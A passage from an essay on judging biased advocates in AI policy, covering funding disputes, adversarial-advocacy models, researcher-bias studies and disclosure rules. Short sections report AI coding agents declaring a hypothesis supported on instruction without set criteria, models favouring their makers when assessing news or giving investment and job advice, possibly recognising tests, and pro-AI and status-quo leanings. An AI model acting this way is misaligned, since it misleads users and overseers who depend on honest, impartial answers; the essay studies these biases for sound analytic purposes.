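| The advocate endorses it | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58% |
| The reviewer endorses it | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| The reviewer criticises it | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
| The advocate criticises it | 0.05 | 0.30 | 14% |

The legislator doesn't have to decide whether the director would endorse an unsafe pause so often because of lying, bias, selection or honest error. The cause doesn't change the calculation unless it changes one of the two probabilities.

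Discounting an endorsement, even heavily, doesn't make it evidence against the policy. If the director would endorse a pause whatever the truth, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the legislator should stay at 50 per cent. Her belief should fall only if the endorsement is more likely when the policy is unsafe than when it is safe. This could happen if, for example, a company paid for a public defence only of the products it privately worried about. But a critic who claims this needs evidence of how the company chooses what to defend, because an ordinary profit motive isn't enough to show it.

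Several endorsements may be little better evidence than one. If five advocates with the director's likelihood ratio judge a pause independently and all endorse it, their combined ratio is 1.36⁵, or about 4.6, which raises a 50 per cent prior to 82 per cent. If the five always take the same position, perhaps because they share a funder and read the same reports, the other four endorsements add nothing and the legislator should stay at 58 per cent. Real groups probably fall between these cases, so a letter with forty signatories could be strong or very weak evidence.

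If the legislator has already read what the pause campaign reads, she might therefore learn more from a lobbyist for light regulation than from a second campaigner, even if the lobbyist is more biased. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader's choice of adviser and find a trade-off between one with similar views, whose information may overlap with her own, and a more biased one with independent or more precise information.

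### When advocates speak against their interest

The last row of the table shows that if the advocate criticises her own policy, the probability that it is unsafe rises from 50 to 86 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when the reviewer criticises it. Her statements are generally less reliable than the reviewer's, but they are more reliable on the rare occasions when she speaks against her interest, meaning that the claim loses her money, status or support. Readers who ignore everything an interested party says would miss this evidence.

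In October 2025 OpenAI was sending legal demands for documents to nonprofits that had criticised it. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by speaking up (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Outside critics of OpenAI would have objected to almost any such demand. Achiam had reasons to keep quiet, so his objection is better evidence than theirs that the company had gone too far.

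But people have more than one interest. An AI safety leader told Zeff that a split was growing between OpenAI's researchers and its government affairs team, so Achiam may have gained respect from colleagues who agreed with him. How strongly his statement counts as evidence depends on how likely he would have been to make it if the subpoenas had been reasonable, and what he stood to lose by making it is only a clue to that.

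Companies that warn about their own products are harder to assess. Companies rarely say that their products might kill everyone, so Anthropic's warnings look like statements against interest. Its critics answer that the warnings help to bring in laws that burden its rivals. If they are right, Anthropic would have a reason to issue the warnings even if AI weren't dangerous, so the warnings would be weaker evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1. In 2026 the company admitted that its tests often couldn't determine how dangerous a model was. This admission is similarly ambiguous, because it was embarrassing but also helped to justify dropping the implied promise to pause.

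### Motive as a weapon

In the same month as Achiam's post, David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fears of AI. He alleged that the company was spreading fear to get laws passed that would help it and burden smaller startups with paperwork.

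Zeff, a TechCrunch reporter, replied that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government, and that Clark's essay, which he had delivered as a speech, sounded genuine. The first point is a fair challenge to the claim that Anthropic gains overall. Clark's sincerity doesn't settle much, because a sincere person can still be biased. Checking the charge about startups against California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, would be more useful. The law sets reporting requirements for large AI companies, so it gives little support to the idea that small ones would be overwhelmed by regulation, though Sacks could answer that stricter laws might follow.

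OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was similarly suspicious of nonprofits. After Elon Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission, several groups also opposed its restructuring, and one of them, Encode, filed a brief supporting him. Kwon said this raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination". OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and six other nonprofits for their communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode about its support for SB 53.

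Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that OpenAI hadn't subpoenaed. He told Zeff that OpenAI seemed to believe in a conspiracy led by Musk, and pointed out that much of the AI safety community is very critical of xAI, Musk's AI company. That is a good reply, because a group that Musk controlled would be unlikely to attack his company. Kwon's question was still legitimate, since secret funding from a rival would be the kind of surprising information that Alexander thinks is worth raising. The answer would have helped people decide how far to trust Encode's word, but it wouldn't have shown whether the restructuring betrayed OpenAI's mission, which a court could judge from OpenAI's own documents.

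Questions about funding can also frighten people into silence. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Whatever OpenAI intended, legislators lose evidence if critics keep accurate information to themselves.

These accusations became much more common in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026), a Washington Examiner investigation, reported that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. Some of the money is easy to trace. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* shows that Coefficient Giving supplied 89 per cent of the known funding of Tarbell, which places reporters in newsrooms to cover AI. Whether Coefficient is an "ally" of Anthropic depends on how much weight one gives to their personal ties.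 If a Tarbell fellow reports that an AI system broke into a company's computers, editors and rival reporters can check the story. They would find it harder to notice which stories nobody at Tarbell had proposed, so the funding matters most in the choice of what to cover.

Other attacks that month had less to do with motive. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticises the evaluator METR partly because its chief executive has advocated open borders. That position gives her no obvious reason to misreport what an AI model can do. The article also objects that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. This alone doesn't show why federal money would make anyone exaggerate the dangers of AI.

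Curi and Caputo obtained a memo by a political adviser to Trump that was circulating in the White House the same week. The adviser attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charitable money, for having "built the AI-doom pipeline", and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the movement's builders. The adviser also brought up veganism, abortion and rights for "digital minds", without directly connecting them to Amodei. Amodei says he isn't a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term. Even if both were devoted members, that would at most be a reason to discount their word, and it wouldn't help Trump judge whether AI agents can break out of their test environments.

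Safety advocates also questioned their opponents' motives. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 tweets into nine lines of attack on AI safety, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Each line of attack surged after Coxon resigned. Many of the loudest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. Johnston concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers" just as well, but concedes that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism.

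The study shows who was repeating these attacks, but it can't show that anyone coordinated them. A resignation that tens of millions of people read about would set off many reactions at once even without a plan, and some of the busiest critics had no known industry ties. Johnston searched for accounts attacking AI safety, so we don't know what a similar search for accounts promoting it would have found. Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* (2025) introduces him as the head of the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' secrecy, so he also has a stake. But readers can check the tweets he found, so how he searched matters more than where he works.

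A follow-up in November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found more direct evidence of payment. It traced tracking links and concluded that a marketing firm, Urban Legend, had probably paid more than 80 influencers to promote articles on AI. Most of the articles favoured the industry, some attacked "AI doomers", and only three leaned towards caution. Urban Legend declined to comment. If the influencers posted for the fee, each post was about as likely to appear whether its claims were true or false, so eighty such posts give a legislator no more evidence than one. The articles could still contain good arguments, which she would have to judge separately.

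### Can competing partisans inform a judge?

If nearly every expert has a side, we might be able to make use of that. Courts rely on lawyers who each argue for one side, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that gathering information this way can be cheaper than hiring one impartial investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers et al., 2003) explains the reasoning.

Suppose a legislator can impose a pause, loosen the rules on AI, or leave the law as it is. There may be strong evidence for a pause, for looser rules, for both or for neither. If she gets evidence for only one change, she should make it. If she gets evidence for both, it cancels out, and she should leave the law alone. She should do the same if she gets none. Finding evidence takes effort that she can't observe, and a contract can't depend on how good the evidence is, so she can only pay the people who look for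 it according to what she decides.

A single researcher who gets paid only when the law changes has an incentive to ignore some evidence. Once she has evidence for a pause, evidence for looser rules would hurt her, because the two would cancel out and she would earn nothing. Two advocates, each paid only if the legislator adopts their own side's proposal, don't have this problem, because neither benefits from ignoring evidence for their own side.

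As an invented example, suppose that investigating either side takes $12,000 of work and has a 40 per cent chance of producing solid evidence. An advocate wins if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent. A $50,000 prize therefore pays her $12,000 on average, which just covers her work, and the two advocates together cost the legislator $24,000. To get a single researcher to commit to investigating both sides rather than one, the legislator would have to offer $150,000 for any change in the law. The researcher would win it 48 per cent of the time, so the average cost would be $72,000, three times as much as for two advocates. If the chance of finding evidence were 50 per cent or more, no prize would be large enough.

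This is a reason to listen to partisans, but it depends on strong assumptions. In the model, advocates can't forge or conceal evidence, but real think tanks can shelve disappointing reports. Similarly, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) lists common criticisms of adversarial trials, including that each side can keep evidence secret to ambush the other. It also notes that prosecutors in the United States often have more resources than the defence, and that the more skilful advocate may win with a weaker case. In AI policy, the best-funded campaigns can afford far more research than a small group like PauseAI US.

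A shrewd listener can work out some of what advocates conceal. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that a decision-maker who understands the subject and knows what each party wants may not need competition between them. If the pause campaign had a reassuring study of hidden data centres, it would show it to her, so if it shows her nothing, she can assume the evidence is unfavourable. This works only if she knows that such a study should exist. The paper also finds that competition isn't generally enough for a less well-informed listener.

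Opponents who share information can also help her catch distortions. *Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions* (2022) lists this among the ways a decision-maker can learn from two hostile sides, along with outside verification and the availability of a compromise. Overlap helps here, though it made the five endorsements nearly worthless, because opponents have a reason to correct each other and allies don't. If the pause director and a lobbyist for light regulation have both read the same report, each will gladly point out what the other left out.

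Advocates might also be more careful if they expected to advise the same people again. In the model in *A Theory of Advocates*, a planner who deals repeatedly with the same biased advocate learns how accurate the advice was, which gives the advocate less reason to distort it. An advocate for an international pause may never build the kind of track record that a lobbyist soon acquires by telling a committee every year what a budget will cost.

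Competition also fails if nobody wants a particular truth to come out. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise a result of Milgrom and Roberts, that when advocates' evidence is verifiable, the full truth comes out if at least one advocate wants it known, whatever it is. The five AI camps meet this condition in many cases. For example, advocates of light regulation will want people to know if a pause would fail, and campaigners for binding rules will want people to know if voluntary safeguards are failing. But if all five policies would do little to reduce the risk, no camp gains by proving it, and each will present only the evidence against its rivals' policies.

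A legislator worried about this could pay for her own inquiry. The economist Hyun Song Shin compared receiving two biased pieces of information with receiving one unbiased piece, and *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) extends that comparison. Neither option is always better. The inquiry, as the unbiased source, informs her better if its staff are likely enough to find good evidence, which in AI policy may require access to models and documents that only the developers have.

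## How incentive bias can be detected

A legislator could better judge how far to discount an advocate's claims if someone had measured the advocate's bias. But people who look for bias choose what to count and compare, and those choices can produce the result they expect. Social scientists argued over this problem in 2026.

### Seventy-one teams with the same data

The data came from an earlier experiment in which 71 teams, totalling 158 researchers, used the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams first reproduced a study that had found no effect, then built 1,253 statistical models of their own. Their estimates of the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

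Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported that pro-immigration research teams tended to find that immigration raised support for social programmes, while anti-immigration teams tended to find the reverse. After adjustment for factors such as the teams' disciplines and skills, the gap between the two groups' estimates was as large as a move from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Five design choices, such as whether to count all foreign-born residents or only each year's net migration, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

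Before the adjustments, the average estimate was 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. The adjustments raised the gap from 0.033 to 0.085, and most of the increase came from adjusting for discipline. That adjustment is sensible because sociologists and economists learn different methods and may also have different politics. But if a discipline category contains only one team, the adjustment accounts for that team's whole average result, so the team has no influence on the comparison between teams with different politics.

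*Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reports that the original analysis left out 80 estimates from four teams, which contradicted the claimed pattern. Once these estimates were included, the effect of politics was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute, describes a wider check in which Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis. The effect was indistinguishable from zero in 81 of them. The other three were the version preferred in the original study and two close variants.

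Borjas and Breznau (2026), who wrote the original study, reject this criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*. They call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no reason to correct their conclusions. A preprint of the reply (Breznau and Borjas, 2026) also suggests that Auspurg and Brüderl may themselves be biased, because they had rechecked more than ten published studies and found fault with every one.

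Critics usually recheck studies that already look doubtful, and a comment saying that a study was fine is harder to publish. Ten failures in a row are therefore less surprising than they would be if critics chose studies at random. Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025) describes a check of 17 economics papers in which, on average, 51 per cent of the robustness tests still gave a significant result. This is a share of tests rather than papers, but if half of all papers failed a recheck, ten random ones would all fail about once in a thousand tries. The critics' motives have no bearing on whether the four teams belong in the analysis.

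Whether or not it counts as an error, the finding depends on how four teams are classified. Both sides also ran many checks and got opposite results. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 versions of the analysis and found an effect in 88 per cent of them, using a looser threshold for significance, while their critics found one in 4 per cent of theirs. Each percentage depends on which versions the researchers chose, so a large number of checks isn't very reassuring when people with a conclusion to defend chose all of them.

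PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results* reports that Borjas first noticed the link between researchers' politics and their results while looking through the public data. He and Breznau then tested it on the same data, which makes a chance pattern look stronger than it is. They describe their work as exploratory, and it now looks like weak evidence of ideological bias. The critics' result is also weak evidence against such bias, because only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration.

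A researcher studying AI policy groups would face similar choices. They could reasonably count Redwood Research as independent of AI companies, because its large grant came from a Facebook fortune, or as linked to one, because its funder has personal ties to Anthropic. With so few groups, that choice might determine the result. A safer approach would be to set the categories before reading any group's conclusions, and then also report the results under the other reasonable classification.

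### Comparing people with different rewards

The most direct test is to compare the conclusions of groups with different funders, as economists did with central banks and education researchers did with programme developers. This comparison can show that conclusions correlate with funding.

Comparing different groups' conclusions can help detect incentive bias only if the groups are answering the same question. *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (Auspurg and Bruderl, 2021) re-examined a project in which 29 teams studied whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. It attributed the wide differences in the teams' results mainly to an unclear research question. "Is a pause safe?" is at least as unclear. One institute may call a pause unsafe because the United States could lose its lead, while another calls it safe because it lowers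 the risk of extinction. A better question for both would be how likely inspectors are to find a secret cluster of 10,000 chips within a year under a particular treaty.

There are also few groups to compare. Suppose six of ten groups funded by AI fortunes endorse a policy, compared with four of ten groups funded by others. If funding made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about a third of the time. Even a clearer gap wouldn't show whether the money had changed anyone's mind or had gone to people who already agreed.

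A change of job or funder offers a better test, because the same person's rewards change. Suppose an independent evaluator joins a frontier developer and within a year lowers her estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 12 per cent. Her former colleagues lower theirs from 20 per cent to 17 per cent over the same year, perhaps because everyone read the same encouraging research. Her estimate fell five percentage points more than theirs. Her new salary and friends might explain the difference, but so might private evidence that the company's safeguards work.

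Her estimate after she leaves the company could help to separate the effect of what she learned there from the effect of the rewards. She would keep most of her knowledge but lose the salary, so if her estimate went back up without new evidence, that would point towards the rewards. This test can mislead, because leaving may bring new rewards, such as the attention that Jacob Coxon got after resigning from Anthropic, and because people often leave after they have already changed their minds.

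Comparing people's views before and after a job change works best with statements they made before they considered moving. Richard Ngo's account of why he accepted certain arguments at OpenAI is useful, but he wrote it years later. Holden Karnofsky published a lot about AI risk before he joined Anthropic, so outsiders could compare his views before and after. With only one person, though, they would struggle to rule out a change of mind unrelated to incentives.

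### Checking advocates against their own record

Forecasts leave a record that is harder to reinterpret. The Brier score, a common measure of their accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Squaring the errors hides their direction, which is needed to detect bias. Suppose the director of the pause campaign gives a 70 per cent chance to each of ten events that would help her policy, such as a particular country agreeing to inspections, and only four happen. If her probabilities were right and the events were independent, four or fewer would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so she was probably too hopeful. To find out whether her incentives contributed, one would need forecasts of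 the same events that people without a stake made at the same time. If those people were just as hopeful, a shared mistake is the likelier explanation, as with the hopes that Anthropic and METR both held in 2023.

A lack of unwelcome results in an advocate's publications can also suggest bias. An institute that does honest research on uncertain questions should get some unwelcome results. Suppose each of its studies has a 20 per cent chance of producing one even though its favoured policy is good. The chance of getting none in 20 independent studies is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. An institute with that record is probably shelving studies or asking only questions unlikely to produce unwelcome results.

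Outsiders usually see only the published studies, so they can't tell whether an institute has withheld unfavourable results. An institute can also admit small faults to make its larger claims more believable. The strongest evidence against bias is therefore a published result that threatens the institute's main claim, such as a pause campaign's report that inspectors would miss most hidden data centres, or a light-regulation group's report that voluntary safeguards had failed.

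### Swapping the conclusion

Biased advocates may demand more evidence for a rival's policy than for their own. Experimenters have tested for this by changing only a study's conclusion. In an early example that Borjas and Breznau describe, Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts differed only in whether these activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript higher when the activists had higher well-being. Finseraas and colleagues found a similar pattern among Norwegian researchers who judged an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups.

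The same experiment would be easy to run on AI policy. Reviewers from every camp could rate the method of a study on whether published model weights help people make weapons, with the study's conclusion reversed at random. If the ratings differed between the two versions, that would show that the conclusion had affected the reviewers' view of the method. Such an effect can be reasonable, because someone who has seen ten good studies reach one conclusion should suspect a mistake in an eleventh that reaches the opposite one.

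A legislator can use a meeting to check informally whether an advocate applies the same standard to different policies. Suppose an advocacy group's director thinks a treaty is good enough if inspectors have a 78 per cent chance of catching a cheat, but rejects a company's safeguard that blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests. She may have a good reason, because an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of getting past the safeguard at least once. But states can also try to cheat more than once, and if she hasn't considered that, she is probably applying a stricter standard to the company.

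The legislator could also ask what finding would end the director's support for a pause. A useful answer names something that could happen, with a date and someone else to measure it, such as "I'd stop supporting this treaty if a trial inspection next year missed more than half of the hidden clusters." With an answer like "if someone proved that AI was safe", her support could survive almost any finding. The director might have no useful answer for an innocent reason, such as believing that no company has the right to impose such risks on others. She could also give a good answer and later explain the finding away. But outsiders could then see that the condition had changed, as they can with Anthropic's promises of 2023.

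Advocates who never say what would count as failure are free to call a mixed result a success. An experiment with AI agents illustrates this freedom. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave immigration data to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times. They then repeated the runs, telling the agents to select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social programmes. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent. In twelve of the 20 repeat runs it set no criterion for reaching a verdict, and in at least ten of those twelve it declared support. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from three to five.

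### Predictions about Anthropic's money

In March 2026 a critic on an online forum for effective altruists turned the funding-capture argument into predictions. If the critic's worry is right, three things should happen within five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares comes to dominate the funding of AI safety nonprofits, with a share of more than 40 per cent.
- Groups that recommend binding constraints on frontier development grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
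- METR's budget grows more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

The critic also said the worry would be proved wrong if more than half of the field's money came from outside the industry and groups produced findings that led to binding constraints on Anthropic. Few people who accuse others of bias are this specific. However, the critic admitted to having no figures for current funding, and many outcomes would fall between the two sets of conditions.

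If Anthropic's share passed 40 per cent, that would show that the field had come to depend on one company's success, but not that anyone's conclusions had changed. The share could rise because the founders kept their pledges and the company grew in value, even if they gave without regard to what recipients said about Anthropic.

The prediction about binding constraints is more central to the argument, but it doesn't separate the constraints Anthropic wants from those it doesn't want. Groups like Public First Action, which uses Anthropic's money to campaign for binding rules, could grow quickly while groups that want a pause shrink. The prediction would then fail even though donors were favouring conclusions that suit the company. Counting the two kinds of group separately would be better.

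The prediction of slower growth could also come true by accident. Suppose slower growth has a 90 per cent chance if donors avoid such groups and a 50 per cent chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, so seeing slower growth would raise someone's confidence that donors avoid such groups from 50 per cent to only 64 per cent. Groups can also grow slowly because their work is poor or because donors dislike their tactics.

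METR's budget could lag behind other groups' because METR turns down industry money that they accept. That would show that independence can reduce a group's funding, but not what donors prefer. A better test would track groups that publish a finding damaging to Anthropic and check whether donations from Anthropic's staff fall the next year, compared with donations to similar groups that published no such finding. This would measure only the donors' behaviour. To learn whether the groups' beliefs had changed, someone would also have to record what they thought before the money came.

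### Why AI policy gives so little feedback

Drug researchers can count deaths in a trial, but an AI catastrophe may happen only once or never. Suppose an advocate thinks her policy leaves a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, while a critic thinks the risk is 3 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 90 per cent if she is right and 74 per cent if the critic is right. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so that outcome would barely help to decide between their estimates.

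Researchers can score advocates' forecasts of events smaller than a catastrophe, such as whether a law will pass or whether a safety test will predict how a model behaves in use. These events happen often enough to reveal a pattern in the forecasts. But an advocate may forecast legislation very well and still be wrong about whether a law would prevent a catastrophe, and her incentives might bias only her judgement of the law's effect.

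Agreement within a group can rise because the group changes its members' minds or because its membership changes, and the two are also hard to tell apart. A survey that follows the same individuals, including those who leave, can separate them, but only if people answer honestly. People whose employer might find out what they said have a reason not to. Borjas and Breznau had a milder version of this problem, since some researchers may have hidden their opposition to immigration from the experiment's organisers.

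### AI models as neutral checkers

Some AI models describe the companies that made them more favorably than they describe other companies. A legislator who asks a model to check an advocate's report could therefore get a biased answer, even though the model has no salary or friends to lose.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked about the stories in 25 ways, such as whether a story was accurate, whether a customer should boycott the company and how regulators should respond. Other models rated how favourable each answer was, from 1 to 5. Finke and Casper then estimated how much each company's models favoured their maker, adjusting for how bad each story was and how generous each model was to all the companies. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that a model always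 fully defends its maker and always condemns the other companies.

| Maker | Estimated favouritism | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Alibaba | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| Meta | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Google | −0.01 | −0.03 to 0.00 |

The effect is about 0.6 points on the five-point grading scale for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI. A user would be unlikely to notice either in a single conversation. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and method before running the experiment, which left them less room for the kind of choices at issue in the immigration dispute.

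The researchers can't say why the favouritism arises. A company might deliberately train a model to favour it, or cause the favouritism by accident, for example by training the model on documents its own employees wrote. The researchers also consider whether a model might develop a goal of protecting its maker without anyone intending it. For each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least. That may be progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

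A second set of experiments found favouritism in ordinary advice. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and mentioned in passing that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's showed a slight bias against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results don't give a fair ranking of companies.

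In another test, a user with an interesting job and a duller but better-paid offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50 per cent of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can reshape a dull job, compared with only 15 per cent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. This resembles the selective search that Kunda described in people. Someone who checked each citation would find nothing wrong. Over half of the answers about an Anthropic offer mentioned a possible conflict of interest, but the model's summaries still leaned towards accepting.

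Betley and colleagues could ask a model the same question hundreds of times and change only the company's name, whereas nobody can repeat the director's career with different donors. A legislator's staff could test a model in the same way before relying on it.

Hiding the writer's name from graders also helps reduce bias. When coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of different models, they favoured some names over others, even though one model had written all the answers. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias. The models that graded answers for Finke and Casper didn't know which company's model had written each answer, and they showed no favouritism either.

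But models can have biases unrelated to their maker's name or the advocate's. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models predicted salaries about 10 per cent higher when only the job's title was changed to one related to AI. If models from every company share a bias towards AI, asking several of them won't cancel it out.

Some models also seem to resist change. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested models on Swiss referendums. Two of them voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots backed an existing policy about 70 per cent of the time, but about 34 per cent of the time when the same trade-off was presented as new. A pause would be a new policy, so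 a chatbot might reject it for that reason alone. The legislator could ask about the pause twice, once as a new proposal and once as if it were already in force and someone proposed to lift it.

Removing names from a question about pausing AI can't hide what a pause would mean for the companies that make the models, because it would affect all of them. One way to look for bias is to keep the facts the same but replace AI with another dangerous technology, such as engineered viruses. If a model supported the pause on viruses but not the one on AI, only a real difference between the two cases would justify the different answers.

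## Disclosure, funding limits and other safeguards

Outsiders can rarely measure an individual advocate's bias, so most safeguards have to work without measuring it. Some change what listeners know or who pays the advocate, and others change how she reaches her conclusions.

### Disclosure

Disclosure costs very little, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes it. The hope is that a legislator who knows who funds the pause campaign will discount its director's advice by about the right amount.

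Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test the effect of disclosing conflicts of interest. Estimators saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers, who had examined the jar up close, sent them a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses learned about this conflict of interest.

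| How the adviser earned money | Adviser's average suggestion | Estimator's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. They guessed about $6 below the advice they got, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know about the conflict of interest. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the extra scepticism didn't fully offset the increase.

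In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons why advisers might exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may expect listeners to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate, or they may feel free to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. A campaign director who tells a committee, "Of course, I work for a pause campaign," could then exaggerate for either reason.

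Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In experiments that Sunita Sah and colleagues published in 2013, people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, since refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private.

Later work is more mixed. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that some experiments find disclosure harmful, while others suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. They doubt the most encouraging experiments, which made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. The same doubt applies to AI policy, because sincere advocates don't appear to be lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment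 in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Disclosure seems more useful when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. A think tank that must publish its donors' names might likewise refuse a gift that would embarrass it.

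Listeners can also discount good work too heavily. In an experiment published in 2012 by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial's methods and whether the summary named a drug company, a public agency or no funder. Doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after a publicly funded one. For example, if 50 per cent would have prescribed it after the public trial, only about 34 per cent would have after the company's. The discount was similar for rigorous and weak trials.

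It is reasonable to trust a rigorous company-funded trial somewhat less, because the company may have left other trials unpublished. But if a registry shows that it published them all, and the trial tested the drug against a strong competitor, there is much less reason for doubt. Readers who remain just as skeptical may miss a good drug, and they give companies less reason to pay for careful trials.

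A more specific disclosure can help readers decide where to be sceptical. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a July report prepared under the conflict rules of the research organisation RAND, is a good model. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and two of them own shares in it. The report's disclosure statement names the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, including standards for red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it). Experts consulted for the report ranked those standards second for cost-effectiveness, and the disclosure alerts readers to check that ranking carefully. It also discloses that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings.

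RAND gave the statement to the peer reviewers and asked them whether the method could have favoured the authors with conflicts. Gekker and colleagues cite research suggesting that such information makes reviewers scrutinise work more closely. But in a large randomised trial reported in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues found that showing authors' disclosures to a medical journal's reviewers made no detectable difference to their ratings of nearly 1,500 manuscripts. RAND's specific questions may work better than disclosure alone, but the trial didn't test them.

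The statement covers four authors, all with commercial interests. It doesn't mention Buck Shlegeris, whose nonprofit, Redwood Research, studies how to control AI systems that might act against their operators. The experts ranked research on AI systems that attack their own infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness, and more interest in it could bring Redwood grants and prestige. Shlegeris may well be right that the subject matters, but a rule that requires disclosure only of commercial interests won't cover a nonprofit's interest in grants and prestige.

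### Refusing money

An organisation can remove a financial incentive by refusing the money. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it had declined donations to stay impartial and to be seen as impartial. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also refuses donations from ordinary employees of frontier AI developers.

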